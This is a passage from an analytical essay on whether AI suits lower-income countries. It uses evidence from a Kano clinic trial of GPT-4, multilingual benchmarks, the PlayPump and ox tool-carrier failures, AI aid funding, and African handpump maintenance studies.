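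The Bank attributes the drop to differences between the British and Vietnamese populations, but the hospitals also differed. Between 4 and 12 per cent of the British patients had COVID-19, compared with 75 per cent in Ho Chi Minh City and 65 per cent in Hanoi, because both Vietnamese hospitals treated only infectious diseases and took the most severe cases. Their patients without COVID-19 probably had other infections, which would be harder to distinguish from COVID-19 than non-infectious conditions. The Vietnamese records also contained some very unlikely blood values, which the researchers kept because real records have errors. A comparison with a British infectious-disease hospital, or a Vietnamese general one, would have helped separate the effect of the country from that of the type of hospital.

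Yang and colleagues recovered part of the lost performance by fine-tuning the British model on some of the Ho Chi Minh City records, which raised its scores to 0.71 there and 0.65 in Hanoi. A model trained from scratch on local records scored 0.66 and 0.64. The foreign model was a usable starting point, though its advantage was small and uncertain. Neither approach matched the British results, which again suggests that the task was harder at these hospitals.

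### A second opinion in Nigeria

The Nigerian case involves a general language model, OpenAI's GPT-4, which first came out in 2023. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, used it to give health workers an instant second opinion at two private clinics in the city of Kano. Many such workers across poor countries keep no records that a developer could train on, so the team wanted to know whether a general model could help "out of the box", as Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues (2025) put it in *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?*

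Between January and May 2025, 21 health workers with about three years' training saw 660 patients. For each patient, the worker wrote a care plan, read the model's comments and wrote a revised plan. A physician then independently examined the patient, treated them, and later judged the two plans without being told which was which. Researchers also ran laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia on patients with relevant symptoms, whether or not anyone had ordered one.

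The model did lead to more tests that the physicians thought unlikely to be useful. The number rose by 27.5 per cent, from a low base of 8.0 per hundred patients to 10.2. The effect also differed by disease.

| Share of patients in the relevant group for whom a test was ordered | Worker alone | Worker with the model | Physician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 54.4% | 50.4% | 24.0% |
| Urinary infection | 7.6% | 11.6% | 4.0% |
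| Anaemia | 9.1% | 14.5% | 4.5% |

With the model, the workers agreed more with the physicians on malaria and less on the other two. The extra tests did not significantly increase the number of cases found. Testing increased even though the team had worded the model's instructions to discourage excessive testing. *An LLM's Medical Testing Recommendations in a Nigerian Clinic* (McPeak, Sautmann and colleagues, 2024) had already examined that problem.

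American medical habits may explain part of the problem, since American doctors can order a urine test without much thought, but the researchers did not test this by running the same experiment in a rich country. Missing information also caused some of the problem. The model's comments improved when the researchers gave it the symptoms that the physicians had noted, but this closed only a small part of the gap between the workers' plans and the physicians'.

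The study also shows that a tool's apparent benefit can depend on who judges it. Three senior doctors from Kano reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, chosen because the physicians' ratings had been especially bad or had changed a lot. They found errors in 63 per cent of the unassisted plans and a rate about 16 percentage points lower in the assisted ones. The physicians who had met those patients saw no significant improvement. The reviewers may have known more about long-term risks, or the physicians may have known which patients would follow a more aggressive treatment. A developer who relied only on the written reviews, or on the health workers' reports of better care in 95 per cent of visits, would have concluded that the tool worked well.

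### Is the gap with English closing?

The World Bank reports that AI models are, on average, about 45 percentage points more accurate in English and French than in 16 African languages. That figure averages strong and weak models, so it is a poor guide to what the best ones can do.

Their progress has been fast. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes their scores in other languages as a percentage of their English scores. In an early edition of Anthropic's *Multilingual support*, the listed models scored between 46 and 79 per cent in Yoruba and between 65 and 90 per cent in Swahili. In the latest edition, the ranges are 87 to 98.5 per cent for Yoruba and 94 to 99 per cent for Swahili, and the best model exceeds 99 per cent in Hindi and Bengali. Earlier editions used exam questions professionally translated from English. Such a test can show that a model reasons well in Yoruba,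 but it reveals little about the model's knowledge of Nigeria.

Other tests cover more practical work. *IndicDBBench* (2026) had models turn questions in Indian languages into database queries. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (2026) tested AI agents, which are models that act through software tools, on multi-step tasks. A task counted as solved if the agent succeeded in at least one of three attempts. *NaijaFacts* (2026) tested models on questions about Nigerian statistics in English, Nigerian Pidgin, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba.

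| Task | Model | In English | In the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translated exam questions, Yoruba | Best Claude model listed | 100 (baseline) | 98.5 |
| Database queries, five Indian languages | GPT-5.6 Luna | – | 6.5 points lower |
| Multi-step agent tasks, all languages tested | Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.7% | 73.6% |
| Nigerian statistics, four Nigerian languages | Claude Opus 5 | 28% | 24% |

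The gap therefore seems to be closing fastest where the model only has to understand a written question. The gap also depends on the skill being tested. *Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) found that the strongest models' mathematics scores varied by only about three points across twelve Indian languages, while their scores for following precise instructions varied by roughly nine to twelve.

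Reliability falls more than peak performance outside English, so people working in English can more often trust the first attempt. On the agent tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 9.1 points below its English result when one success in three attempts was enough, 14 points below when it had a single attempt, and 17.5 points below when it had to succeed all three times.

AI models are also worse at writing in a language than at reading it. *AfriScience-MT* (2026) compared translations of scientific text between English and six African languages. The average score rose from 49.6 for Google's Gemini 1.5 to 55.6 for Gemini 3.1. The score for Yoruba into English rose from 46.0 to 55.7, but the score for English into Yoruba rose only from 18.9 to 20.0. A model could therefore interpret a health worker's Yoruba questions correctly but reply in poor Yoruba.

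Cheaper models are further behind. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tested 121 models on the knowledge of Swahili needed to teach young children to read. Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked only 25th but answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly. Gemma 4 12B, a Google model small enough to run on a good desktop computer, answered 66 per cent correctly. A project that cannot afford a leading model may still face the language gap that the leading models have mostly closed.

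### Why some gaps may persist

The questions on Nigerian statistics have one of the smallest language gaps in the table, but only because the English score is so low. Claude Opus 5 answered 28 per cent of them correctly in English, so perfect Hausa would have helped it very little. With only 100 questions per language, differences of a few points between languages could be chance, but 28 per cent is plainly poor. A model with a search tool might look up some of the answers, if somebody has published them.

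Often nobody has collected the local data needed to make AI work well in poor countries. Many of these countries' statistical offices lack money, and their data sit in separate agencies or on paper. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, interviewed 13 practitioners and other experts for a report it produced in late 2025 and early 2026. It distinguishes language data from what it calls context data, such as pictures of local crop diseases. It blames the shortage partly on companies that hoard data to stay ahead of competitors, and partly on a mismatch between the data people collect and the data that would be useful.

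Developers also improve what they measure. Markus Goldstein of the Center for Global Development, a think tank, suggested to Rethink Priorities that Google and Meta do not treat performance in languages such as Swahili and Yoruba as a key indicator. Anthropic, another large developer, does publish scores for both in its table, but Africans speak more than 2,000 languages, and a model's ability in most of them is unplanned. In *Lost in the Tower of Babel* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 omitted Akan, a major language of Ghana, from its list of supported languages, then translated an Akan sentence correctly. Such unplanned ability can be useful, but users cannot tell how far to rely on it.

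Few tests measure anything beyond the model itself. In *Next-Billion AI Index*, Rawat, He and colleagues (2026) criticise the usual benchmarks for ignoring cost, connectivity and cheap devices. Independent checks on systems already in use are rarer still. In *Open Veins of AI Auditing*, Galdon Clavell and Magaard (2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments in a decade across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, South Asia and Southeast Asia. Their organisation carries out such audits and would benefit from more demand for them, but they name the cases they counted. One Latin American system they audited was meant to predict which children were at risk of harm, but it frequently scored kinds of children who were absent from its training data, and in practice it detected poverty.

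### The case for general models

The best argument against applying the inappropriate technology hypothesis to AI is that a general model, unlike a seed, serves customers with many different problems. The company that trains it recovers the cost from all of them, so a Nigerian farmer can use reasoning ability that American programmers paid for. A model's skill in one language also often carries over to another, even when the developer was not aiming for that, as with Akan.

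Comparisons with locally built models support this argument. Sarvam AI, an Indian company, trained its models for Indian languages with help from the Indian government. In *L3Cube-IndicQuest v2* (2026), Google's general-purpose Gemma 4 31B beat Sarvam's similarly sized model on factual questions in all ten languages tested, including Hindi, where it led by 28 points. In *VakyArth* (2026), which tests whether models grasp implied meaning in four Indian languages, Gemma also beat a Sarvam model more than three times its size. These results show that a country could spend a great deal on a local model and still be better served by a foreign one, though they don't show that Indian data are useless, because the models differ in design as well as training data.

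General models are also cheap to adapt. A developer can describe local conditions in the instructions at almost no cost. A more involved method is retrieval, in which software searches local documents and passes the relevant ones to the model with the user's question. Buenos Aires did this for a WhatsApp service that guides residents through more than 1,300 government procedures. Fine-tuning costs more than either, but of 23 possible remedies, it was the only one that Rethink Priorities considered promising with even medium confidence. That rating reflects the opinions of three researchers, and adaptation can also make a model worse. *AFRILANGTUTOR* (2026) found that models given further training on African languages did worse than the originals at tutoring English speakers in those languages, perhaps because the extra training had prepared them for different tasks.

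General progress in AI will probably fix most of the language problems for widely spoken languages with a fair amount of text, at least for people who can use a leading model. Handling dialects and writing fluently in languages such as Yoruba will probably require more examples from native speakers. Even a better model cannot deduce this year's maize price in Kano or recognise a disease that nobody has photographed. It can make better use of such information, which makes local data more valuable, but somebody still has to pay to collect it.

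Professional norms fall in between. A strong model can follow Nigeria's treatment guidelines if a developer supplies them, and a current model may well do better in Kano than GPT-4 did. But the Kano team had already told GPT-4 not to order needless tests, and what it actually did became clear only when physicians examined the patients and laboratory results. However good the model becomes, developers will need that kind of local evidence to tell whether its advice fits.

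A better model helps least with problems caused by physical conditions. Better software can partly compensate for a dim photograph, and a model that runs on the device does not need to upload anything. But if the photograph does not show the back of the eye, no model can make a diagnosis from it, and the clinic needs a darker room, a better camera or more time with each patient.

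## Why did donors pay for technologies that users did not want?

Much of what went wrong with donated technology happened because the people who paid for it were not the people who used it. A shopkeeper who stocks a bad pump loses money when customers don't buy it, but a charity that gives the same pump away may lose nothing, because the people who dislike it never paid for it and have no budget to spend elsewhere. Many AI projects in lower-income countries are also paid for by someone other than their users.

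### When the payer is not the user

Write v for what a device is worth to its user, in money, and c for what it costs. In a market, a sale needs v ≥ c. With a gift there are two separate decisions:

the donor buys if b ≥ c, and the user accepts if v ≥ a.

Here b is what the purchase is worth to the donor, and a is what the user gives up by accepting, such as a morning's work or an older device. Suppose a pump costs $14,000 and a village values it at $1,000. The village would never buy the pump, but it will accept one if it gives up nothing by doing so, and the donor may take its acceptance as evidence of demand.

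The outcome then depends mostly on b. Most donors want villagers to be better off, but they find out slowly whether they are. A donor knows within weeks how many pumps a contractor has installed, but has to send somebody back two years later to learn whether people like them. A new invention also gets more attention than a fortieth handpump. A photograph of a child on a merry-go-round doesn't show how long her mother waited for water. And when a grant lasts three years, the worst repair bills for a fragile device come after the final report.

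Some donors also have commercial interests. Starkey, in *Animal traction for agricultural development in West Africa* (1988), observed that British, Dutch and French projects generally supplied ox ploughs from their own countries, and that donors seldom consulted farmers about the choice. He thought that donors had neglected working animals partly because they were promoting tractors made in their own countries, and had later supported the use of animals partly because oxen look good in brochures.

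### The PlayPump

The PlayPump is a merry-go-round that pumps water from a borehole into a 2,500-litre tank on a seven-metre tower as children spin it. Stanford Biodesign's *PlayPumps International* (2012) traces the idea to a borehole driller near Johannesburg in 1989. Trevor Field, an advertising executive, licensed it in 1994. He planned to sell advertisements on two sides of the tank to pay for maintenance and to put public health messages on the other two. His company, Roundabout Outdoor, won a World Bank prize in 2000.

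In 2005 the reporter Amy Costello presented the pump on American public television as a hopeful story about water in Africa. She later investigated what had become of it for FRONTLINE/World's *Southern Africa*. Jean Case, who supported the project with her husband Steve, the founder of America Online, told her that the 2005 film was the first thing she showed potential funders. In September 2006 Laura Bush, then First Lady, announced $16.4 million for PlayPumps over three years, of which the US government pledged $10 million and the Cases' foundation $5 million. Stanford Biodesign reports $10 million from each of two American government programmes, which would exceed the announced total.

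PlayPumps International, the charity that promoted the pump, aimed to install 4,000 in ten countries by 2010 and bring clean water to as many as 10 million people, or 2,500 per pump. Even at the maximum of 1,400 litres an hour that the promoters claimed, supplying each person with just ten litres a day would have taken about 18 hours of continuous spinning. Donors could have calculated this without visiting a village. The money was also well short of the target. At the 2007 price of about $14,000 per pump, $16.4 million would buy about 1,170 pumps, while 4,000 would cost $56 million. The charity planned to raise more than $60 million in all.

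UNICEF's *An Evaluation of the PlayPump Water System as an Appropriate Technology* (2007) drew on visits to South Africa, Mozambique and Zambia that August and September. By then Roundabout Outdoor had installed more than 900 pumps, over 90% of them in South Africa. Although other findings were much less favourable, the evaluators found real advantages. The PlayPump broke down less often than ordinary handpumps, its tap stood well away from the borehole, which reduced contamination, and rural children could play on it. Some women in South Africa and Mozambique did not mind turning it.

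| | What the promoters promised or partners expected | What evaluators heard or found |
|---|---|---|
| Output | Up to 1,400 litres an hour | About four hours to fill the tank, or 625 litres an hour, according to some people in Mozambique |
| Price | A fall to about $4,500 | A rise from $6,500 to about $14,000 in two years |
| Money for upkeep | Advertisements on the tank | No advertisements on 75% of the pumps visited in Zambia |
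| Repairs | A visit within a few days | No contact details on 75% of the pumps visited in Zambia, and 25% in need of some repair |

Every woman the evaluators interviewed in Zambia disliked operating the PlayPump, and at one site adults paid children to play on it. At 63 per cent of the Zambian sites, users told the evaluators that nobody had properly consulted them or offered them a choice, and that they preferred the handpump the PlayPump had replaced. UNICEF's Zambian percentages are all close to whole eighths (63 per cent is about five eighths), so the evaluators may have visited as few as eight sites there. Eight sites would be too few to estimate a national rate, but enough to show that the problem existed.

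Many people working on water supply objected to the PlayPump's price of $14,000. UNICEF reported their view that the same money would pay for several ordinary wells or boreholes with handpumps. Stanford Biodesign quotes the charity WaterAid as putting the number at four or more, with sanitation and hygiene education included. The $14,000 usually bought no new source of water, because installers generally fitted the PlayPump to an existing borehole, often in place of a handpump. The sellers did not provide a breakdown of the price when UNICEF asked for one.

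The sales terms also encouraged installation at poor sites. PlayPumps International wanted at least 100 pumps in an area, so that one maintenance crew would have full-time work. Some countries did not have 100 suitable boreholes close together, and UNICEF warned that installers would use unsuitable ones to make up the number. UNICEF also reported that donors from outside the water sector had put considerable pressure on the governments of Zambia and Malawi to sign agreements. Villagers who received a PlayPump lost a working handpump, and in many places nobody had asked whether they accepted the exchange.

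UNICEF had a stake in the pump because it had introduced it to Mozambique before Save the Children took it up there. *Evaluation of the PlayPumps installed in Mozambique* (Erpf and Obiols, 2008), written for the Swiss consultancy Skat, examined the results when the country had about 100 of the pumps. Stanford Biodesign quotes several of its findings. Users complained that collecting water now took 114 minutes instead of 47. In most schools, children often just sat on the wheel and chatted, but they rushed over and spun it fast when the evaluators walked towards it. An aid worker in Malawi saw the same thing happen whenever a foreigner took out a camera, so donors who visited may have believed that the pumps were busy all day.

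The government did not release the Mozambican evaluation, but FRONTLINE/World obtained it and reported that some pumps had been out of action for up to 17 months. The evaluators called maintenance "a real disaster". Save the Children's country director told Costello that all of its several dozen pumps were working in December 2007, but only 13 still worked when she returned. The evaluators partly blamed Save the Children for not testing the sites properly, and Field said he had warned the charity that the pumps would never work there. Both asked PlayPumps International to pay for replacing the dead pumps, but it refused to release the money. It had raised millions for new pumps, while upkeep depended on advertisements that few companies wanted to place in remote villages.

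### How the donors found out

In 2009 Jean Case wrote on the Case Foundation's website that local contractors could not keep pace with repairs. In the same post she credited PlayPumps International with helping to bring clean water to "millions of people" through "hundreds of new pumps". Each pump would have had to serve more than 2,000 people to reach even two million. That October the charity gave its remaining pumps and some money to Water For People, which would offer the PlayPump as one option among several. In November the charity's *An Update from PPI* (2009) told small donors about "exciting new developments" and better access to water in hundreds of communities.

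Jean Case published a fuller account under her own name in May 2010, titled "The Painful Acknowledgement of Coming Up Short". Writing for the Case Foundation, she admitted that the initiative had missed its aggressive goals, and said that the pump worked best at large primary schools and that charities tend to hide their mistakes. In Giving Compass' *The value of acknowledging philanthropic failures* she later remembered this as announcing to the universe, "We failed!" The post was gentler than that, and in it she still expressed pride in the project's successes.

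UNICEF had documented most of the problems by October 2007, and its report circulated among major funders while PlayPumps International went on raising money, so a lack of information does not fully explain the donors' decisions. Women in Mozambique had called and texted the repair line and received no answer, and they could not withhold payment or switch to another supplier. Costello, however, could threaten the donors' reputation, which they valued. A short public letter admitting difficulties appeared at about the time she began asking questions, although the charity had already hired a new chief executive that May to reconsider its plans. While she was preparing her second film, PlayPumps International decided to deal with the broken pumps in Mozambique, and the villagers got their handpumps back.

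### The wheeled tool carrier

The wheeled tool carrier failed without the celebrity and haste that might explain the failure of the PlayPump campaign, which lasted only a few years. Agricultural engineers kept working on the carrier for three decades. It is an ox-drawn frame on wheels to which a farmer can attach a plough, harrow, seeder or cultivator, or a platform that turns it into a cart. *Perfected yet rejected* (Starkey, 1988) follows its history through more than thirty countries and fifty designs. Its promoters everywhere called it successful, but very few farmers adopted it. The book was published by GATE, the German appropriate technology agency, so part of the movement was willing to pay for an account of its own failure.

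The idea appealed to engineers because one frame costs less than the frames of five separate implements. Starkey points out that sharing a frame also concentrates the risk. Suppose each implement has a one-in-ten chance of breaking during the season, independently of the others. A farmer with a separate plough, seeder and cart will lose all three in about one season in a thousand. If all three depend on one frame with the same breakage rate, a broken frame or a flat tyre will stop all of them in one season in ten. The frame probably breaks more often than a plough, because it is more complicated and the farmer has to keep changing its attachments.

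Researchers kept reporting favourable results because they tested the carriers under their own conditions. Economists modelled the profit a farmer could expect, often using trials on research stations, where the oxen might be bigger and better trained, the soil different and the operators more motivated than in a nearby village. Starkey himself had produced such a model in 1981, for ploughing with animals in general. He wrote that the models for tool carriers convinced donor agencies rather than farmers. The donors then paid for further redesign.

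Researchers could see that sales were poor but did not conclude that the idea was wrong. *Animal Drawn Multi-Purpose Tool Carriers* (1982) called the implements economically and technically viable, but said farmers had successfully adopted them in only a few West African countries. *Animal-Drawn Wheeled Tool Carrier* (1985) conceded that the large majority of farmers had not adopted them, because they did not save enough time to justify a heavy investment. It still presented them as an appropriate form of mechanisation and pointed to newer work in India and Brazil. According to Starkey, everybody who knew of the carriers seemed to believe that farmers somewhere had adopted them widely, though this had never happened. People running a disappointing project could therefore blame local conditions.

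West African farmers did adopt some new equipment. In the Sahel they bought steel-framed carts with roller bearings and pneumatic tyres, although these were relatively expensive. In The Gambia, a government extension programme had taught villages to plough with pairs of oxen since 1955, but farmers copied a system from Senegal that used single donkeys and lighter tools. By 1988 they were using more donkeys than oxen. One reason, which an economist on a research station would probably have left out of a model, was that thieves did not steal donkeys because their meat had no value there.

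### What donors can say in their defence

Donors also paid for successes. Governments and foundations financed the tropical crop breeding of the Green Revolution, which companies had little reason to attempt. Without donors, users' opinions would count for more, but only if those users could pay. A family may badly need clean water but be unable to pay for a well, so the amount a user can pay (v) may be far below the benefit.

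Jean Case's main defence was that innovation requires risk and that the public tolerates less failure from charities than from businesses. Such risks can be worthwhile even if most projects fail. If a donor spends $1 million on each of ten projects, nine fail completely and the tenth produces $20 million of benefits, the benefits are twice what the donor spent, although someone who looked only at the nine failures would judge the programme a failure.

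But this calculation works only if failures stay small and harm nobody. A hundred PlayPumps, the smallest order the charity wanted, cost $1.4 million. In 2007, UNICEF recommended that the pump remain in a pilot phase outside South Africa and that installers use only boreholes that had never had a pump, unless the community asked otherwise. Twenty pumps on such boreholes would have cost about $280,000 and revealed most of the same faults without taking a handpump from anyone. Field, however, had expanded his factory in expectation of the promised millions, and a former communications manager for PlayPumps recalled pressure to install as many pumps as possible.

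Someone who pays for a technology that others use can still have a financial reason to care whether it works for them. In southern Mali and northern Côte d'Ivoire, cotton companies lent farmers the money for oxen and implements and then bought their crop. If the equipment did not help, the company risked a smaller harvest and unpaid loans. Starkey credits marketing organisations, including these companies, with most of the rapid spread of ploughing with animals there. The companies' interests only partly matched the farmers', since a cotton company gains nothing directly from a better millet harvest.

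### Who pays for AI in lower-income countries

In AI projects for poor users, too, the people who pay are often not the people who use the product. Rethink Priorities counts users' inability to pay among the main barriers to such projects. Its researchers listed 60 barriers and classified 34 as general problems of development work, 20 as problems of any digital technology and only six as specific to AI. One of the general problems is that governments often don't take over the funding of pilots that donors paid for. The list comes from interviews, reading and brainstorming, so the proportions are rough, but they suggest that the history of the appropriate technology movement is relevant to AI.

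The researchers estimate that aid agencies and philanthropists have committed about $302 million to AI for social purposes in low- and middle-income countries since 2017. They started from another team's worldwide total of $410 million, removed projects for rich countries and counted half the value of projects that covered both groups. The figure could be too high or too low, because some of the money went to data science more broadly and the totals for some calls for proposals were never disclosed. The researchers see a less than 5 per cent chance that it is wrong by more than a factor of ten. The estimate averages about $33 million a year, roughly twice the three-year sum that Laura Bush announced for PlayPumps.

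Britain, Canada and Sweden have been the most active governments, and the Gates Foundation the most active philanthropy. The foundation gave $5 million in 2023 for projects using language models and has put $15 million into "scaling hubs" in Rwanda and Nigeria. It belongs to a funders' group with several aid agencies and another foundation. The group's members have committed more than $100 million, and its programme to gather evidence on what works is worth £2.75 million.

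Funders prefer individual projects to the shared resources that many projects need. Rethink Priorities found 25 programmes that made grants to particular implementers and only three that paid for infrastructure such as training data. These are counts of programmes, not dollars, and the foundation Coefficient Giving commissioned the work because it was considering grants for shared resources. Still, the pattern is what one would expect when the people who pay for a technology are not the people who use it. A donor that pays for a midwives' chatbot can report a named product, a launch date and a number of users. If it pays instead for recordings of spoken Hausa that fifty teams later use, the benefits appear in those teams' reports and the donor gets little credit.

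The mix of funders is changing. The researchers think it about 70 per cent likely that official aid for AI will fall over the next five to ten years, and they expect Britain's role to shrink after its announced cuts. Markus Goldstein of the Center for Global Development told them that AI gets a disproportionate share of aid because it is the "new shiny thing". If so, that money would be easy to lose when something newer comes along. Technology companies could more than make up for a fall in aid. OpenAI's non-profit arm has promised $25 billion for health and for resilience to AI, more than eighty times the $302 million. But its work of this kind has so far concentrated on the United States, and nobody knows how much of the $25 billion will reach poorer countries.

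Companies gain different things from aid than governments do. A company that gives away access to its own model resembles the Dutch agency with its Dutch ploughs, because free users may become paying customers and the programme may be hard to move to a competitor's model later. But a company that hopes to charge users later also has a reason to care whether they come back. Aid agencies and foundations need results to show to ministers, taxpayers or trustees, often before anyone can know whether the project helped. A ministry in the receiving country may want a flagship project that voters can see, but that visibility may also lead its successors to drop the project.

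### Refusal and usage logs

A farmer can refuse an AI service much more easily than a village can refuse a PlayPump. She can ignore or delete a crop-advice app, and installing it does not remove her existing source of advice. But if the ministry dismisses the extension workers who used to visit her, the app has replaced them, just as the PlayPump replaced the village's handpump. People also have little choice when an institution chooses the system. The diabetic patients in Thailand could not pick a different screening tool when Google's system rejected their photographs, and families in Latin America could not opt out of a system that scored their children's risk of harm.

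Unlike the pumps, software lets a provider record every question, every failed request and every user who never returns. Similar records from Mozambique would have revealed an idle pump within days, instead of leaving it for an evaluator to find as much as 17 months later. Funders could also use such data to compare projects. Suppose two apps each cost $100,000. One signs up 10,000 people, of whom 300 still use it a year later, and the other signs up 2,000, of whom 1,200 still use it. A funder who looks only at registrations will choose the first app, at $10 each against $50, even though it cost $333 for each lasting user and the second cost $83.

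Even lasting use is a poor measure of benefit where people have no alternative. Fetching water became so much slower after the PlayPump arrived that a meter timing people at the Mozambican pumps would have recorded more than twice as much use per trip. A chatbot that gives confusing answers may likewise receive more messages than one that answers clearly the first time. Users' opinions are also a limited guide, since the health workers in Kano were much more impressed by GPT-4's help than the physicians were. Usage logs also omit everyone who has no phone or who gave up before registering.

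PlayPumps' funders had UNICEF's evaluation and kept going, so better data alone would not have been enough. Providers also have to lose money when users are dissatisfied. A donor could arrange this by giving a clinic a budget instead of a tool and letting it choose among competing AI services, a better camera or another nurse. The clinic's managers might choose badly, and their interests are not always those of their patients, but a provider would lose income if they stopped using its service.

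## Who keeps a technology working after the project ends?

A clinic that chooses its own equipment still needs someone to repair it. The best evidence on maintenance comes from handpumps. African villages have hundreds of thousands of them, governments and charities have surveyed them repeatedly, and a visitor can check in a minute whether a pump produces water.

### Pumps that villagers could repair

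At first, governments relied on mobile crews who drove out from a depot to repair pumps. Colin (1999) describes a system in which each crew was responsible for 500 pumps. As the number of pumps grew, the crews fell behind, and a broken pump stayed out of use for 45 days on average.

In 1981 the World Bank and the United Nations Development Programme began a testing project that eventually covered about 2,700 pumps of 70 models in 17 countries. Many designs were poor, and the engineers had expected this to explain the failures, but *Community Water Supply* (Arlosoroff, Tschannerl and colleagues, 1987) reported that pumps also stood idle because mechanics, tools or spare parts were missing, or because nobody could pay for a crew to come.

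The project's remedy was village-level operation and maintenance. A pump qualified if a village caretaker with little training and a few tools could maintain it, if factories in the country could make it, and if it was robust and cost-effective. The project later extended the idea to the pump's management. Villagers, usually through a committee, would decide when to service the pump, choose a repairer and pay them directly from users' contributions. Central maintenance cost between $0.50 and $2 per user per year, while well-planned village maintenance could cost as little as five cents.

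Local repair also promised to be quicker, which matters because of some simple arithmetic. Over a long period,

share of time working = time between failures ÷ (time between failures + repair time).

The share of time a pump works depends on how long it runs before breaking and how long the repair takes, including the wait for a mechanic. A pump that runs for nine months and then waits three months for repair works 75 per cent of the time. Doubling the running time to 18 months raises this to 86 per cent, and so does halving the wait to six weeks. But it may be possible to cut the wait much further, and if repairs took two weeks, the pump would work about 95 per cent of the time. With a three-month wait, it would have to run for four and a half years between failures to do as well.

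Arlosoroff and colleagues compared two pumps. One runs for 18 months before it breaks, but a crew takes two months to come and fix it, so it works 90 per cent of the time. The other breaks every eight months, but a local mechanic repairs it within a week, so it works 97 per cent of the time.

The formula assumes that somebody eventually repairs every pump. Suppose 20 of 100 villages have permanently abandoned their pumps, while the pumps in the other 80 run for nine months and then wait 18 days for repair. About 75 pumps would be working on any given day, the same number as if all 100 ran for nine months and then waited three months. Faster repairs would help a lot if every pump waited three months, but very little if 20 pumps had been abandoned.

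### How many pumps work?

Surveyors usually report a functionality rate, the share of installed devices working on the day they visit. *Functionality of handpump water supplies* (Foster, Furey and colleagues, 2019) combined data from 38 countries in sub-Saharan Africa and estimated that the region had 680,000 handpumps in 2015, of which 175,000, about one in four, were out of order. Installing that many pumps would have cost between $1.5 billion and $2.5 billion. The share out of order ranged from 11 per cent in Burkina Faso to 58 per cent in Burundi, where the data covered only 229 pumps.

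An older, much-quoted figure put the share out of order at 36 per cent, but it was based on experts' estimates for 20 countries, so the newer, lower figure is weak evidence of improvement. *The need for a standard approach to assessing the functionality* (Bonsor, MacDonald and colleagues, 2018) reports that estimates of between 15 and 50 per cent have persisted since the 1970s, despite the growing emphasis on community management.

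Foster and colleagues think most of their figures understate the problem, because surveyors miss pumps that villagers have dismantled or forgotten, and may count a pump as working if it gives any water at all. In *An analysis of hand pump boreholes functionality in Malawi*, Mkandawire, Mwathunga and colleagues (2020) showed how much the definition of "working" matters by visiting 200 boreholes in five districts in late 2016 and applying increasingly strict standards.

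| Standard | Share of boreholes that met it |
|---|---|
| Gives some water on the day | 74% |
| Also gives at least ten litres a minute | 66% |
| Also out of order for less than 30 days in the past year | 55% |
| Also meets World Health Organization limits for bacteria and chemicals | 43% |

A government that reported only the first figure would count 31 of every 100 boreholes as successes even though their water was slow, unreliable or unsafe.

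Pumps also tend to get worse with age. Murray's *Rural Water Point Functionality* covers 1,805 water points in charities' programmes in nine African and South Asian countries. Of those built within the past year, 92 per cent worked, compared with 79 per cent of older ones, whose average age was only three and a half years.

Truslove, Coulson and colleagues (2020), in *Barriers to handpump serviceability in Malawi*, followed the decline further with data on 21,997 Afridevs, the best-known pump designed for village repair. Where users paid a monthly fee, 88 per cent of one-year-old pumps worked as designed, compared with 68 per cent of fifteen-year-old ones. Where they paid nothing, the figures were 83 and 43 per cent. With monthly fees, most of the deterioration was in pumps that still gave water, but less of it or of worse quality. A survey that recorded only whether a pump gave water would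 miss this. Truslove and colleagues left out abandoned pumps and counted rehabilitated ones as new, so the real decline is probably steeper.

### Do committees and fees help?

In Ghana's Afram Plains, pumps with a committee and regular fees worked more often, as they should if village management is effective. Fisher, Shields and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding handpump sustainability*, analysed 1,470 water sources, most of them handpumps, in 570 communities. After adjusting for pump type, district, groundwater and other factors, they found that the odds of a source working were 1.9 times as high where users paid for water. If 75 per cent of sources work without a fee, that would mean about 85 per cent with one. The odds were 1.6 times as high where the community had identifiable management, though this result could more easily be due to chance. The age of the source made no significant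 difference after these adjustments.

Fisher and colleagues also built a probability model of how the causes interact. It predicted that 97 per cent of sources would work if a community had management, fees, savings and all the necessary tools, and could get parts and a mechanic within a day. With all of these factors at their worst, 59 per cent would work. Tools had a particularly strong effect in the model, but the surveyors had not collected data on them. The model estimated who had tools from the other answers, so the 97 per cent is an untested projection.

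A survey of 600 sites in Ethiopia, Malawi and Uganda was much less encouraging. Whaley, MacAllister and colleagues (2019), in *Evidence, ideology, and the policy of community management in Africa*, asked groups of villagers about money, repairs, decisions and outside support. They included informal management arrangements as well as official committees, since in some villages one or two people do all the work. They rated 73 per cent of the arrangements as having medium or high capacity, but found no strong link between capacity and whether the pump fully worked. In Malawi, 86 per cent of the arrangements were sound, but only 55 per cent of the boreholes supplied water reliably and quickly enough.

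The two results conflict less than they seem to, partly because the studies defined a working source differently. In Ghana it only had to give water, while Whaley and colleagues also required a good flow and few breakdowns. More importantly, a committee can meet regularly and keep honest accounts but still be unable to afford a new pump rod. In the three-country survey, affordable repair was the best predictor of a working pump. It was also where villages did worst, with 62 per cent of sites weak or lacking it altogether. Fees in Ghana may have mattered because they paid for parts, but the link could also run the other way, since people are unlikely to keep paying for a dry pump. *Longitudinal borehole functionality in 15 rural Ghanaian towns*, a much smaller three-year study, found that the method of payment did not predict which boreholes worked.

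Committees cannot fix every fault. A caretaker can replace a seal, for example, but can do little about a borehole that a contractor drilled in the wrong place. MacAllister, Nedaw and colleagues (2022), in *Contribution of physical factors to handpump borehole functionality in Africa*, took apart the pumps on 145 boreholes in the same three countries. They found corrosion in 53 per cent of the galvanised pipes and damage in 82 per cent of the plastic ones. Nearly one in five boreholes was in rock where water moved too slowly to sustain a handpump.

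Whaley and colleagues attribute the long life of community management partly to its ideological appeal, both to people who wanted villagers to have more power and to lenders who wanted governments to spend less. During structural adjustment, governments dismissed many of the mechanics who had supported the villages. Truslove and colleagues add that community management freed donors and charities from responsibility for upkeep while they still claimed to empower the people they served.

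### Paying a company to keep the water running

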